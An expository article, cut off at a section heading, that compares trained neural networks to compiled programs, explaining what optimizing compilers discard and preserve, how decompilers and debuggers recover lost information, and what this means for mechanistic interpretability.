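# Information Lost in Compilation and the Missing Source Code of Trained Neural Networks

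## What is being compared when a trained network is likened to a compiled program?

A compiler translates source code, the text that people write, read and edit, into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. A decompiler turns a binary back into readable program text. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware, and engineers use them on old software whose source code is missing.

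A neural network is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called training sets those numbers. People can run the finished network and see that it works, but they learn almost nothing about how it works by looking at the numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out how a network works by studying its insides, and its founders likened the job to reverse engineering a compiled program. The comparison is imperfect because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, did not start out as source code.

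### From source code to binary

In *LLVM*, a chapter about the compiler toolkit of that name, Chris Lattner describes the usual compiler as having three parts. The front end reads the source code, checks it for errors and builds a tree that records its grammatical structure. It then translates the tree into an intermediate representation, a simple language between the programmer's language and the processor's. The optimizer rewrites this intermediate code to make it faster or smaller while keeping its observable behaviour, meaning what can be detected from outside the program (its outputs, its calls to other systems and whether it ends). The back end then chooses machine instructions, puts them in order and assigns values to registers, the processor's small, fixed set of storage slots.

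Lattner gives two small C functions that each add two whole numbers, `a` and `b`. `add1` returns `a+b`. `add2` returns `b` if `a` is zero, and otherwise calls itself with `a` lowered by one and `b` raised by one. `add2` has a comment above it that this may not be the most efficient way to add.

In the intermediate code, the comment is already gone. The `if` has become a comparison followed by a jump to one of two labelled places. The C type `unsigned`, a whole number that cannot be negative, has become `i32`, which records that the number takes up 32 bits but not whether it can be negative. The compiler has added temporary names like `%tmp1`. The names `a`, `b`, `add1` and `add2` are still there, but the processor doesn't need them, and the back end replaces the temporaries with registers that it reuses for one value after another.

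The two functions also return the same answer for every pair of inputs, so an optimizer may reduce `add2` to a single addition. Both source texts would then compile to the same machine code, and nobody could tell from the binary which one the programmer had written. Compilation is many-to-one in the sense that different inputs can produce the same output. A real compiler has many chances to merge programs like this. In LLVM 2.8, Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and related languages, ran 67 optimizer passes in a row at its `-O3` setting.

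### What a decompiler attempts

*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 405 studies, traces the earliest decompilers to the 1960s, when programmers built them to move software from one kind of machine to another. Cristina Cifuentes's 1994 doctoral thesis gave the field a framework that runs roughly like a compiler in reverse. A machine-specific front end decodes the binary, a general middle stage analyses it, and a back end writes the result in a chosen programming language. The Hex-Rays decompiler, released in 2007, made C-like text the standard output. Ghidra became open source in 2019 and gave researchers a production-quality decompiler to build on.

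The middle part of a decompiler does most of the reconstruction. It traces where the program sets and uses each value, regroups jumps into loops and conditionals, and infers each value's type from how the code handles it. Suppose a binary repeatedly reads the values 4 and 8 bytes past some address, adds them, and subtracts the sum from the value 12 bytes past the same address. A decompiler can reasonably propose a record with three number fields, which it will name after their positions, as in `v0004`. The programmer may have called them `fee`, `tax` and `balance`, but a binary stripped of its names no longer contains those words.

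So decompilation does not in general recover the one original program, as Shimane and colleagues put it, but works from whatever the compiled file still contains. *SoK* (2026), a review of how reliably language models recover source code, attributes the difficulty to compilation being many-to-one and sets the more modest practical goal of producing a readable program that does the same thing as the binary. Here, "recovered program" means readable program text that someone offers as an account of a binary or, later, of a network.

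### How a network gets its weights

A neural network has an architecture and weights, which together determine what it computes. The architecture is fixed and specifies how many layers the network has, how many units each layer contains, how the units connect and what operation each unit performs. The weights are the numbers used in those operations. For a given input, each unit takes on a value, called its activation.

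The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, works through a network small enough to check by hand. The task is "exclusive or", or XOR. There are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and the right output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A plain weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant cannot do this, and the best such formula outputs 0.5 every time. The textbook's network therefore puts a layer of two units, h₁ and h₂, between the inputs and the output y:

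h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This architecture has nine weights, counting the added constants, and some of them are zero here. The unit h₁ counts how many inputs are on, and h₂ comes on only when both are. The output is the count from h₁, minus 2 when h₂ is on.

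The textbook's authors chose these weights themselves. Training finds weights without anyone choosing them, usually by a method called gradient descent. It begins with small random weights and measures how wrong the network is on a set of examples. For XOR the measure can be the average squared error over the four cases,

J(θ) = ¼ Σ (f\*(x) − f(x; θ))²,

where θ stands for all the weights, f\*(x) for the right answer and f(x; θ) for the network's output. The procedure then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the error, and moves every weight a small step that way:

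θ ← θ − η∇J(θ),

with η the size of the step and ∇J(θ) the list of slopes. It repeats this, for a large network over an enormous number of examples, until the error is very low.

The error depends only on the output y. The examples specify y but not h₁ or h₂, which is why people call such layers hidden. Other weights would work equally well. Setting h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂ also gives the right answer in all four cases, but this network compares its inputs, while the textbook's network counts them. Gradient descent could settle on either, depending on the random starting weights. Goodfellow and his co-authors warn that in practice it usually would not find a solution as clean as their whole-number one.

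From here on, "trained network" means a network whose weights came from gradient descent, and "network with a known program" means one whose weights someone wrote or compiled from an explicit plan, like the textbook's.

### Olah's comparison

Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", compared trained networks to compiled software in an informal June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The first two columns of the table below follow his list of parallels, and the last applies them to the XOR network that counts its inputs.

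| Ordinary software | Neural network | In the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Weights | The nine numbers |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture | Two hidden units using max(0, ·), then a weighted sum |
| Memory | Activations | The values of h₁ and h₂ for one input |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | h₁, the number of inputs that are on |

The idea predates the note, which is its fullest early statement and is sometimes mistaken for its origin. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), much of which Olah wrote, had already likened weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to registers or variables. Later that year, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defined mechanistic interpretability by comparing it to turning binaries into human-readable source code.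 *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, traces the analogy back further, to a 2015 piece in which Olah compared networks to functional programming.

The comparison appealed partly because it offered an argument that understanding a network is possible. A network that takes in images or text has so many possible inputs that nobody could understand it by going through them. Olah notes that considering only realistic inputs does not help much, since an arbitrary object could enter almost any photograph from any side. But programmers understand programs with just as many possible inputs by reading the code, which is finite and far shorter than a list of everything the program could do. A network's weights are also a finite description, even though the largest language models had hundreds of billions of them in 2022.

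The comparison also gave researchers a place to start. You can't understand a line like `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for. A reverse engineer has to work that out, often after first deciding where one variable in memory ends and the next begins. Olah thought that interpretability faces an almost identical problem, and that breaking activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably its central task. These pieces are usually called features. In the simplest definition, a feature is a property of the input that people can put into words, such as the presence of a car in a picture, and that the network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. The direction can line up with a single neuron (also called a unit) or run across many.

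Olah was not satisfied with that definition because it excludes features that people do not understand. He preferred to define features as whatever independent units a network's activations break down into. Counting every function of the input as a feature would be too loose, since a detector for "car or cat" would then qualify as much as a detector for cars. The analogy is weaker here than the table suggests, because a programming language defines what a variable is, while researchers still disagree about what a feature is and have to settle that partly by looking at networks.

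How encouraging the analogy is also depends on what software reverse engineers achieve in practice. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah guessed that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, though perhaps not impossible. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda had pictured the goal as full decompilation to source code and was surprised to learn that experts rarely attempt it. They look only for the function they care about. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda was running Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He had moved away from hoping to reverse engineer models completely and saw the field as one useful tool among many.

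### Discarded information and information that never existed

Olah's table has no row for source code or the compiler. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* had proposed training as the compiler and the dataset plus the architecture as the source code, but a dataset hardly explains how the network works. The omission from Olah's table is easy to overlook because someone reverse engineering a binary usually has no source code either.

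The two situations are still different. The compiler dropped the comment above `add2`, but anyone who finds Lattner's file can still read it. No such file exists for the first hidden unit of a trained XOR network, because nobody ever meant that unit to do anything. *Deep Feedforward Networks* could explain its hidden units only because people had picked the weights.

*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on whether people can understand trained weights, also distinguishes the two by their history. A compiled file and a set of weights look equally meaningless on the screen, but people know the compiled file had a source because they wrote it, while the source of a network "never existed as text at all". The essay then moves a little too quickly to decompilers, which engineers use when the source is missing. A guess about a missing source can be wrong even if nobody ever finds out, because that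 source was a definite text. For a network, which had no such text, it is unclear what a guess would be wrong about.

Training also loses some information that once existed. The final weights generally do not let anyone reconstruct the random starting weights or the order of the training examples. People also made design decisions, but according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design the training process, and the network's capabilities come from learning. At no stage was there a description of the steps the network would take to get from input to output.

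One of Yona's main techniques for reverse engineering is to think like the programmer. A behaviour can be implemented in many ways, so the analyst asks which one a programmer would have chosen, and thinks in C to avoid getting lost in clutter that the compiler added. A trained network has no programmer to imagine. It is also unclear which abstractions suit a network. Rousell observes in *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* that people designed the abstractions of programming, while useful abstractions for networks will have to come largely from the architecture and from the operations that training happens to produce.

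An analyst who has a binary but no source code is in much the same position as an interpretability researcher who has only a network's weights. But people who build decompilers can test their methods on programs whose source they have, by compiling them and comparing the decompiler's output with the original. Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of 116 studies that used machine learning to propose or improve a decompilation method supported their claims by matching recovered items, such as variable names, against reference answers. No trained network comes with reference answers of that kind. Researchers can get them for a network with a known program, but they then have to ask whether methods that succeed there also work on networks produced by gradient descent.

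This raises the questions of what anyone can recover and what to check it against. For a binary, the limit on recovery depends on what the compiler left in the file and on what analysts already know about how people write programs. For a trained network, it is not settled what kind of thing there is to recover. Analysts can check a decompiler's output against the original source code if a copy survives, or against the binary if not. They can check an account of a trained network only against the network itself, and someone has to decide whether the account must match only the network's outputs or its internal steps too.

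## What does an optimizing compiler destroy, and what must it preserve?

Take a short C file that works out how much trim to buy for a square window:

```c
/* Trim for a square window, plus 1 cm to spare. */
static int around(int x) {
    return (2 + 2) * x;            /* two uprights, top and bottom */
}

int f(int width) {
    int old_estimate = width * 7;  /* no longer used */
    return around(width) + 1;
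}
```

On x86-64, the processor family in most PCs and servers, an optimizing compiler can reduce `f` to two instructions:

```
lea eax, [rdi*4 + 1]
ret
```

The `lea` does all the arithmetic, and the `ret` returns to the code that called `f`. The compiler produces these instructions in several steps, and each step discards different information.

### From nine lines to two instructions

Inlining replaces a function call with the function's body. `around(width) + 1` becomes `(2 + 2) * width + 1`, which removes the name `around`, its parameter `x` and the division of the work into two functions. Because `static` keeps other files from using `around`, the compiler can also drop the original function.

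Matt Godbolt argues in *Inlining* (2025) that inlining matters less for the call it saves than for the other optimizations it makes possible. His example is a helper that converts a letter to upper or lower case depending on a flag. One caller always sets the flag to "upper". Once the compiler has copied the helper into that caller, it can determine that the lower-case half will never run there, and it leaves that half out of the caller's machine code.

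Constant folding does arithmetic on known numbers during compilation. Here it replaces `2 + 2` with `4`, which loses the reason for the two 2s, that a window has two uprights plus a top and a bottom. Nikita Popov (2023) gives a slightly longer example in *LLVM: Canonicalization and target-independence*. LLVM first multiplies out `(x + 2) * 3 + 5` to get `x * 3 + 6 + 5`, then folds the constants to get `x * 3 + 11`. We can't recover the 2 and the 5 from the 11, since `(x + 1) * 3 + 8` simplifies to the same expression.

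Dead-code elimination removes code that cannot affect what the program does. Nothing reads `old_estimate`, so the compiler removes the multiplication by 7, which was the only sign that somebody once estimated the trim differently.

That leaves 4 × `width` + 1, and the back end must choose instructions and registers to compute it. Register allocation assigns each remaining value to one of the processor's registers. *Addressing the adding situation* (Godbolt, 2025) explains that on Linux the first integer argument arrives in `edi`, the lower half of the 64-bit register `rdi`, and the result is returned in `eax`. It also explains why compilers use `lea`, short for "load effective address", for ordinary sums. Processor designers meant the instruction for calculating memory addresses, but it can add one register, another register multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8, and a constant without accessing memory.

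The name `width` is now gone. The register `rdi` is simply where a first argument goes, whatever it measures.

### Registers that change roles

So little of `f` survives that there is almost nothing left to allocate to registers. The function `process` in *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates register allocation better. *DeCompCert* describes a decompiler for the output of CompCert, a C compiler whose developers have proved most of its steps correct.

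`process` takes a number `x`, calls `compute(x)`, and stores the result in `y`. If `x` is zero, it returns `finish(y)`; otherwise, it returns `x + y`. On a 64-bit ARM processor, the argument arrives in register `x0` (unrelated to the variable `x`). `compute` will overwrite `x0` with its result, so the compiled code first copies `x` to another register, `x19`.

| Moment | Register `x0` | Register `x19` |
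|---|---|---|
| `process` starts | `x` | a value belonging to the caller |
| Just before the call to `compute` | `x` | `x` |
| Just after the call | `y` | `x` |
| On returning, if `x` is not zero | `x + y` | the caller's value again |

No single register holds `x` throughout, and `x0` holds three different values within a few instructions. A decompiler that treated each register as one variable would produce a confusing program.

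Other parts of the source survive in a different form. The test for `x` being zero has become a jump that happens when `x` is not zero. `return finish(y)` has become a plain jump to `finish`, which will return straight to whatever called `process`, so the decompiler has to recognise the jump as a function call. The compiler has also added instructions, with no counterpart in the source, that save the caller's value of `x19` and restore it afterwards.

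The types are also less certain. As Priya and colleagues point out, the calling convention shows which registers may hold arguments, but not whether they hold numbers, addresses or parts of a larger record. The test on `x` uses only the lower 32 bits of `x19`, which suggests that `x` is a 32-bit number.

### Many-to-one translation

Another programmer might have written the window function this way:

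```c
unsigned f(unsigned n) {
    return 1 + (n << 2);
}
```

The expression `n << 2` shifts the bits of `n` left by two places, which multiplies it by four. This version has no helper, comments or leftover estimate. It also uses a different name for the input, and its numbers cannot be negative. A compiler can still compile it to the same `lea` and `ret`.

Compilation is irreversible because it is many-to-one. Let C(s) be the binary that a compiler makes from source s, and let D be a decompiler. If s₁ and s₂ are different texts but C(s₁) = C(s₂), then D receives the same input in both cases and returns the same text, which cannot be both s₁ and s₂. So no D satisfies D(C(s)) = s for every s. A decompiler can still make good guesses, because some of the source texts that lead to a given binary are far more likely than others.

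An unlimited number of sources can also compile to the same binary, since a programmer can change the comments and most of the names without affecting it. Priya and colleagues describe every decompilation as, in effect, one representative of a class of equivalent sources.

Compilers deliberately erase some differences between equivalent programs. Popov explains that LLVM rewrites equivalent expressions into one preferred pattern, called the canonical form, so that later optimizations only have to match that pattern. For instance, LLVM turns `x + x` into `x << 1`. The choice of canonical form is sometimes arbitrary, and it may not suit the processor. The x86 back end can change `x << 1` back to `x + x` to use `lea`. An addition in the binary is therefore poor evidence that the programmer wrote an addition.

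Godbolt gives a few examples of programmers trying and failing to get around this. In *Multiplying with a constant* (2025), he replaces a multiplication by 522 with three shifts and two additions, hoping for faster code, and the compiler turns them back into a multiplication. In *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025), he writes four strange functions for adding two unsigned numbers, including one with a loop and one that calls itself, much like Lattner's `add2`. The compiler reduces all four to the same single `add` instruction.

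The merging is incomplete, though. According to the documentation for MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, most compilers have steps that put code into canonical form, but MLIR's own are best-effort. Two programs that always behave alike can still compile to different instructions, so some of the programmer's choices remain in the binary.

### Deleted, merged and implied information

Information can be missing from a binary in different ways. The compiler deletes comments and dead code outright, and the binary would be the same if they had never existed, so nobody can recover them by analysing the binary alone. `old_estimate`, the lower-case half of Godbolt's helper and the note about the uprights were all lost this way.

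Compilers merge other information. After inlining, `f` still does the work of `around`, but nothing marks where one function ended and the other began. Compilers can also split functions. In *Partial inlining* (2025), Godbolt shows a compiler copying a function's quick initial check into its callers while leaving the long computation in one shared place, which gives the binary a boundary that wasn't in the source. Loop iterations can merge too. In *When compilers surprise you*, also by Godbolt, the source loop adds up numbers one at a time, but the compiled loop adds two at a time, using a single `lea` to compute the sum of `x` and `x + 1` as 2`x` + 1.

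The compiler also merges variables that take turns in a register, like `x` and `y` in `process`, and identical pieces of code. Kell and Stinnett (2024), in *Source-Level Debugging of Compiler-Optimised Code*, give the example of an `if` whose two branches both end by adding one to `x`. The compiler can keep a single copy of that addition after the branches, so one instruction in the binary corresponds to two lines of source. A debugger stopped there could in principle work out which line to show from the value that decided the `if`, as long as the program has not overwritten it. Debuggers cannot yet do this because they look up the source line in compiler-generated tables using only the instruction's address.

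Some variables have no register or memory location in the compiled program, but their values can still be inferred. For example, a compiler can unroll a loop that runs exactly four times into four consecutive copies of its body, so no register needs to hold the index `i`. The program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, still shows which copy is running. If `i` counts up from 0 and the third copy is running, `i` is 2.

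Kell and Stinnett work through a similar case in which the compiler replaces an index with a pointer. Instead of counting `i` upwards and looking up `data[i]`, the binary keeps the address `p` of the current item and moves it along. Each item takes up 4 bytes, so a debugger can calculate

i = (p − data) / 4

and show the programmer a variable that the running program does not have.

However, implied information helps a decompiler less than it helps a debugger. A debugger normally has the source and the compiler's debug information, which show that `i` existed. Someone with only the binary sees four similar groups of instructions, which a programmer could have written by hand. Anyone who assumes there was an index can easily compute the value 2, but the binary does not establish that the source had one.

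### What the compiler must preserve

The C standard limits what a compiler may discard or change. It describes how a program would run on an imaginary machine that carries out the source literally, then requires a real compiler to reproduce only part of the result. The clause *5.1.2.3 Program execution*, from the 1999 version, lists the minimum. When the program ends, its files must contain what the literal execution would have written. Exchanges with interactive devices must happen as specified, so that a prompt appears before the program waits for an answer. The program must also access any variable marked `volatile` as the source specifies, because something outside the program, such as hardware, may be reading or changing it.

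The compiler must preserve the program's observable behaviour. This requirement doesn't cover functions, variable names or the order of internal calculations, so the compiler could change `around` freely.

CompCert's developers state the contract as a theorem, and they have a computer-checked proof of it. Write Beh(P) for the set of observable behaviours a program P can have. Each behaviour is a record of the program's input, output and `volatile` operations, together with whether it ends and how. If the compiler accepts a source program S and produces C, then

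for every b in Beh(C), there is a b′ in Beh(S) such that b = b′ or b improves on b′.

The theorem allows S more than one behaviour because the C language leaves some choices open. In `g() + h()`, the compiler may call either function first. If each prints a different word, the source permits two outputs, and the binary usually produces only one of them. Somebody reading the binary sees a fixed order that the programmer may not have cared about.

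"Improves on" covers the case where the source program goes wrong. According to CompCert's *Module Complements*, the compiled program may replace behaviour that goes wrong with better-defined behaviour, but it may not do the reverse. Safety properties therefore carry over. If someone proves that every possible behaviour of S is acceptable, every behaviour of C is acceptable too, and nobody has to repeat the proof on the machine code.

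CompCert deliberately leaves running time and memory use out of observable behaviour. Optimization is meant to change both, so it would hardly be possible if the compiler had to preserve them. But leaving them out also means that the compiler need not preserve some things programmers care about. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory with zeros after using it. If nothing reads the zeros, writing them has no observable effect, and dead-code elimination may remove the step. Kell and Stinnett mention cryptographic code of this kind, along with code that must take the same time for every input, as cases where programmers resort to blunt measures such as writing in assembly language.

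Ordinary compilers also break the contract by accident. The CompCert manual quotes a team that spent two and a half years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they had tested by then silently produced wrong code for some valid program. The same team later tested a development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors. CompCert's correctness proof leaves out about a tenth of the compiler's algorithms, including assembling and linking. With an ordinary compiler, the binary may not do what the contract requires, and a decompiler that reproduces the binary faithfully will reproduce any compiler bugs too.

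### How undefined behaviour loosens the contract

The contract has a large exception for undefined behaviour. *Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography* (2019) quotes the C standard, which defines this as behaviour for which it "imposes no requirements". The standard's example is integer overflow, where the result of a calculation is too big for its type. This applies to signed types like `int`, because the standard defines unsigned numbers to wrap around to zero and continue from there.

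The first version of `f` contains an example. An `int` usually has 32 bits and a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. If `width` is 400,000,000, then `width * 7` is 2,800,000,000, which does not fit. The program never uses that product, but the source computes it, so the standard places no requirements on this run of the program. The binary skips the multiplication and returns 1,600,000,001, the sensible answer. The compiled program can therefore behave better than its source guarantees, and its two instructions don't show that the source overflows when `width` is large.

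Undefined behaviour can also remove things that the programmer wanted. Suppose a careful programmer adds a check to the top of `f`:

```c
if (width + 1 < width) return -1;
```

The condition can be true only if adding one overflows. Since `width` is signed, overflow is undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens, treat the condition as always false, and remove the check as dead code. The result can be the same `lea` and `ret` as before, so a reader of the binary cannot tell whether the programmer thought about overflow. In the `unsigned` version, the compiler has to keep the check because the condition is true for the largest number.

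Undefined behaviour can also affect how the compiler treats earlier code. If a function divides by `b`, the compiler may assume that `b` is not zero, since division by zero is undefined, and simplify an earlier test of whether `b` is zero. The C standard now limits such simplifications by requiring that any observable behaviour before the undefined operation still take place.

*Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026) cites earlier findings that such optimizations sometimes create security bugs and make programs only slightly faster. The C committee has begun to shorten the list of undefined behaviours. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the committee had voted to remove 45 items for the next version of the standard, but that signed overflow was still on the list.

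### Lost state and debugging

Kell and Stinnett think a program can be both well optimized and easy to debug, though people usually assume it can only be one or the other. In their view, the real obstacle is lost state, meaning values the running program once had and no longer keeps.

A compiler can write debug information alongside a binary, recording which source line each instruction belongs to and where to find each variable. In DWARF, a widely used format, the entry for a variable can be a formula, such as the one that calculates `i` from `p`. Kell and Stinnett describe this as moving a computation out of the program and into the debug information. If the source sets `i` to zero and then immediately sets it to another value, the compiler can drop the first assignment from the binary and record that `i` should be treated as zero on that line.

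This works as long as the formula has something to work on. Kell and Stinnett give a case like this:

```c
t = f();
int i = t + 1;
for (i = x; ...)
```

Nothing reads the first value of `i`, so the compiler removes the addition. The debug information could still describe `i` as `t + 1`. But if `t` has no other use, the compiler will reuse its register, and the value of `t` will be gone by the time the programmer inspects `i`. The debugger could recompute `t` if `f` only did arithmetic on values that are still available, but not if `f` read a key press, because the debugger can't repeat the user's input.

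They propose that the debugger keep the state that the program drops. In the extreme case, the debugger would run an unoptimized copy of the program alongside the optimized one, with the same input. This is possible because the compiler's contract requires both versions to perform the same input and output, so the debugger can line them up at each input even if they work quite differently in between. The programmer would have to attach the debugger some time before the moment of interest, and passing the input to the copy would take extra work. Nobody had built a full system of this kind when they wrote, although debuggers that record and replay a whole run already keep state in a similar way.

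Current debugging tools recover much less information than optimized programs retain. Kell and Stinnett report that debug information from ordinary compilers is routinely incomplete or wrong. When a debugger marks a variable as "optimized out", the compiler may just have failed to record its location.

Correct debug information is also hard to define. If a program adds one to `x` three times in a row, the compiler can replace this with a single addition of three. A programmer who asks the debugger to stop whenever `x` changes might reasonably expect three stops, as in the source, or one, as in the binary. The compiler's contract does not determine which is correct, because both programs have the same observable behaviour. Kell and Stinnett conclude that the question has no answer until someone specifies which view of the program the debugger should give. Even a decompiler that recovered the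 exact original source would not settle it, because source code does not record how its variables correspond to registers.

### Spurious gotos

Much of what optimization does to a program's structure shows up in decompiled code as `goto`, a C statement that jumps to a labelled line. When a decompiler cannot fit one of the binary's jumps into an `if` statement or a loop, it prints a `goto`. In *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) investigate where these `goto`s come from.

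Basque and colleagues took 1,150 functions from Coreutils, a collection of basic command-line programs, compiled them with the C compiler GCC at its `-O2` setting, and decompiled them with Hex-Rays. The output contained 3,002 gotos. They traced each one to a cause by switching off parts of GCC and examining its intermediate files, and arrived at a list of nine compiler transformations.

One is jump threading. Suppose a function prints "first" if `a` and `b` are both true, then always prints "second", then prints "third" if `b` is true. If the program has just printed "first", `b` must be true, so the program doesn't need to test it again. The compiler therefore puts an extra copy of the step that prints "second" right after "first", followed by a jump directly to "third". The decompiled program prints "second" in two places and has a `goto` that the programmer never wrote.

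Cross jumping does the opposite. If a function has `return -1` in two places, the compiler can keep one and replace the other with a jump to it. A decompiler therefore has to merge copies to undo jump threading but make new ones to undo cross jumping, and it needs a way to tell which has happened.

Turning off optimization does not eliminate all the spurious gotos, because around 17% of them came from transformations that GCC applies even at `-O0`, its setting for no optimization. The study also understates the total damage to structure, since Basque and colleagues turned off inlining to keep track of the functions.

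They then built SAILR, which looks for signs of these transformations and reverses them, and compared it with other decompilers on 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages. DREAM and rev.ng are earlier methods that avoid `goto` by duplicating conditions or code. Basque and colleagues had to reimplement both for the comparison. The distance in the table estimates the number of changes needed to turn the decompiled function's control flow, its pattern of branches and loops, into that of the source.

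| | Gotos | Average distance from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | 1,367 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 22.64 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 22.52 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 25.5 |
| DREAM | 0 | 45.99 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 71.29 |

The programmers wrote 1,367 gotos, so a decompiler that prints none has also removed some that belonged there. DREAM and rev.ng are the furthest from the source. SAILR prints fewer than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays, but it is no closer to the source by the distance measure. That measure is rough. For one large function, Basque and colleagues estimated a distance of 306 when the true distance was 4.

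SAILR also worked on compilers it had not been designed for, which is better evidence for their diagnosis. On 433 Coreutils functions, it cut the gotos from about 450 to between 150 and 170 for two other versions of GCC and for Clang. On a small test of 45 functions compiled with Microsoft's compiler, it produced 12 gotos, compared with 14 for Hex-Rays. Compilers evidently distort programs in regular ways, and someone who has studied a compiler can undo part of its distortion.

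### Optimized Rust

C is close enough to machine code that a decompiler has relatively few high-level abstractions to recover, while Rust has more. In *Decompiling Rust*, Zhou (2025) compiled five Rust programs of 200 to 300 lines in debug mode, which keeps most of the original structure, and in release mode, which optimizes heavily. Zhou then decompiled both versions with Ghidra and scored selected functions for names, types and control flow.

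Average scores were mostly between 1.2 and 1.4 out of 8 in both modes. Generic types, which let a programmer write one function for many kinds of data, almost completely disappeared. The Rust compiler makes a separate copy of such a function for each type it is used with, so the binary contains only the type-specific copies. In the release version of one program, a function that went through a list and another that handled each item had become a single function.

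The totals are hard to interpret. Variable names alone averaged about 1.2 out of 2, which would leave almost none of the total for everything else, yet Zhou describes the recovery of control flow as moderate. The programs were small and written for the test, and Ghidra tends to treat whatever it decompiles as C. Zhou also chose only functions that were still present after compilation, so the sample excludes any that inlining removed.

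Release builds lost more type information than debug builds, as expected, but their control flow was slightly clearer on average because the optimizer had removed redundant branches. Optimization can therefore make a program easier to follow while taking it further from what the programmer wrote.

One of Zhou's simplified examples also shows why the contract matters to someone reading decompiled code. In the debug version, a function stops the program with an error message if a value is missing, but in the decompiled release version it simply returns. A correct compiler must not remove an error message that the program could produce, so either the compiler had established that the value is never missing, or the decompiled code does not match what the binary does.

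## How much of the lost information can be recovered, and from where?

Decompilers can restore some of the information that compilation removes. Some of it leaves traces in the binary, and some can be inferred from fixed rules of the compiler, the processor and the operating system. Recovering the rest depends on patterns in how people write programs, which a machine-learning model can learn from large collections of source code. Names recovered from traces are usually certain, while names predicted from these patterns are guesses, though sometimes very good ones.

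### Traces and fixed rules

In *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) show a C function that reports an error if it receives an empty address. The programmer wrote the call that reports the error as `set_error("help.c", 436, ERR_INTERNAL_PTR, 0)`, and the decompiler printed `set_error("help.c", 436LL, 2LL, 0LL)`, where `LL` only marks a large whole-number type. The source file's name and the line number survived because the program passes them to `set_error` when it runs. `ERR_INTERNAL_PTR` was the programmer's label for the number 2, and only the number reached the binary.

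The name `set_error` survived because this binary still had its symbol table, a list of function and variable names that vendors often strip out before release. Engel, Verbeek and colleagues write in *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* that even a stripped binary keeps the names of functions it borrows from shared libraries. Those names are useful because the library's definition fixes what each function accepts. If a program passes a value to `strcpy`, which copies text, the value should be the address of some text.

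Library code that the linker has copied into the binary may not be labelled, but a tool can match its bytes against a catalogue of known functions. This can recover a function's true name, but only if someone has already catalogued the function. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, find this technique in both Cifuentes's decompiler from the 1990s and Hex-Rays.

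Some information looks lost but can be recovered. In one of Dramko and colleagues' examples, the decompiler prints the two-character text `"}\n"` as the number 2685. The characters have the codes 125 and 10, which the processor stores in an order that makes them read together as 125 + 256 × 10. Anyone who knows that the value is text can recover the characters exactly, but the number alone doesn't show that it was text.

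### Types

Machine code shows a value's size in bytes much more clearly than its type. *Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers* (Soni, Dutcher and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on compiled C programs stripped of their debug information, which served as the answer key. Hex-Rays did best, identifying the correct type for 35.69% of variables in unoptimized programs and 49.74% in optimized ones. It correctly identified only 17 to 20% of the records defined with `struct`.

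A pointer holds the address of another piece of data, and in machine code it looks the same as a whole number of the same size. Of the 5,462 pointers Hex-Rays located in the unoptimized programs, it got the size right for about 96%, recognised 64% as pointers, and worked out what kind of data they pointed to for 44%.

Soni and colleagues counted only variables stored in a function's own area of memory, and optimizers move many variables into registers. The optimized programs had 3,492 variables that counted, compared with 28,564 in the unoptimized ones, so the better score on optimized programs doesn't mean that optimization helps.

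A wrong type can also change what the recovered program does. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether each of five numbers is greater than zero. The decompiler angr produced a tidy version but declared the numbers `unsigned`, so −1 becomes a huge positive number and passes the check. Ghidra's version was clumsy but correct. Soni and colleagues ignored the difference between signed and unsigned types, so they would have scored angr's types here as correct.

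When several types fit the compiled code, a tool has to choose one. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how type recovery has moved from hand-written rules and constraint solving, which looks for types consistent with every use of a value, to models trained on examples.

### The remaining defects in decompiled C

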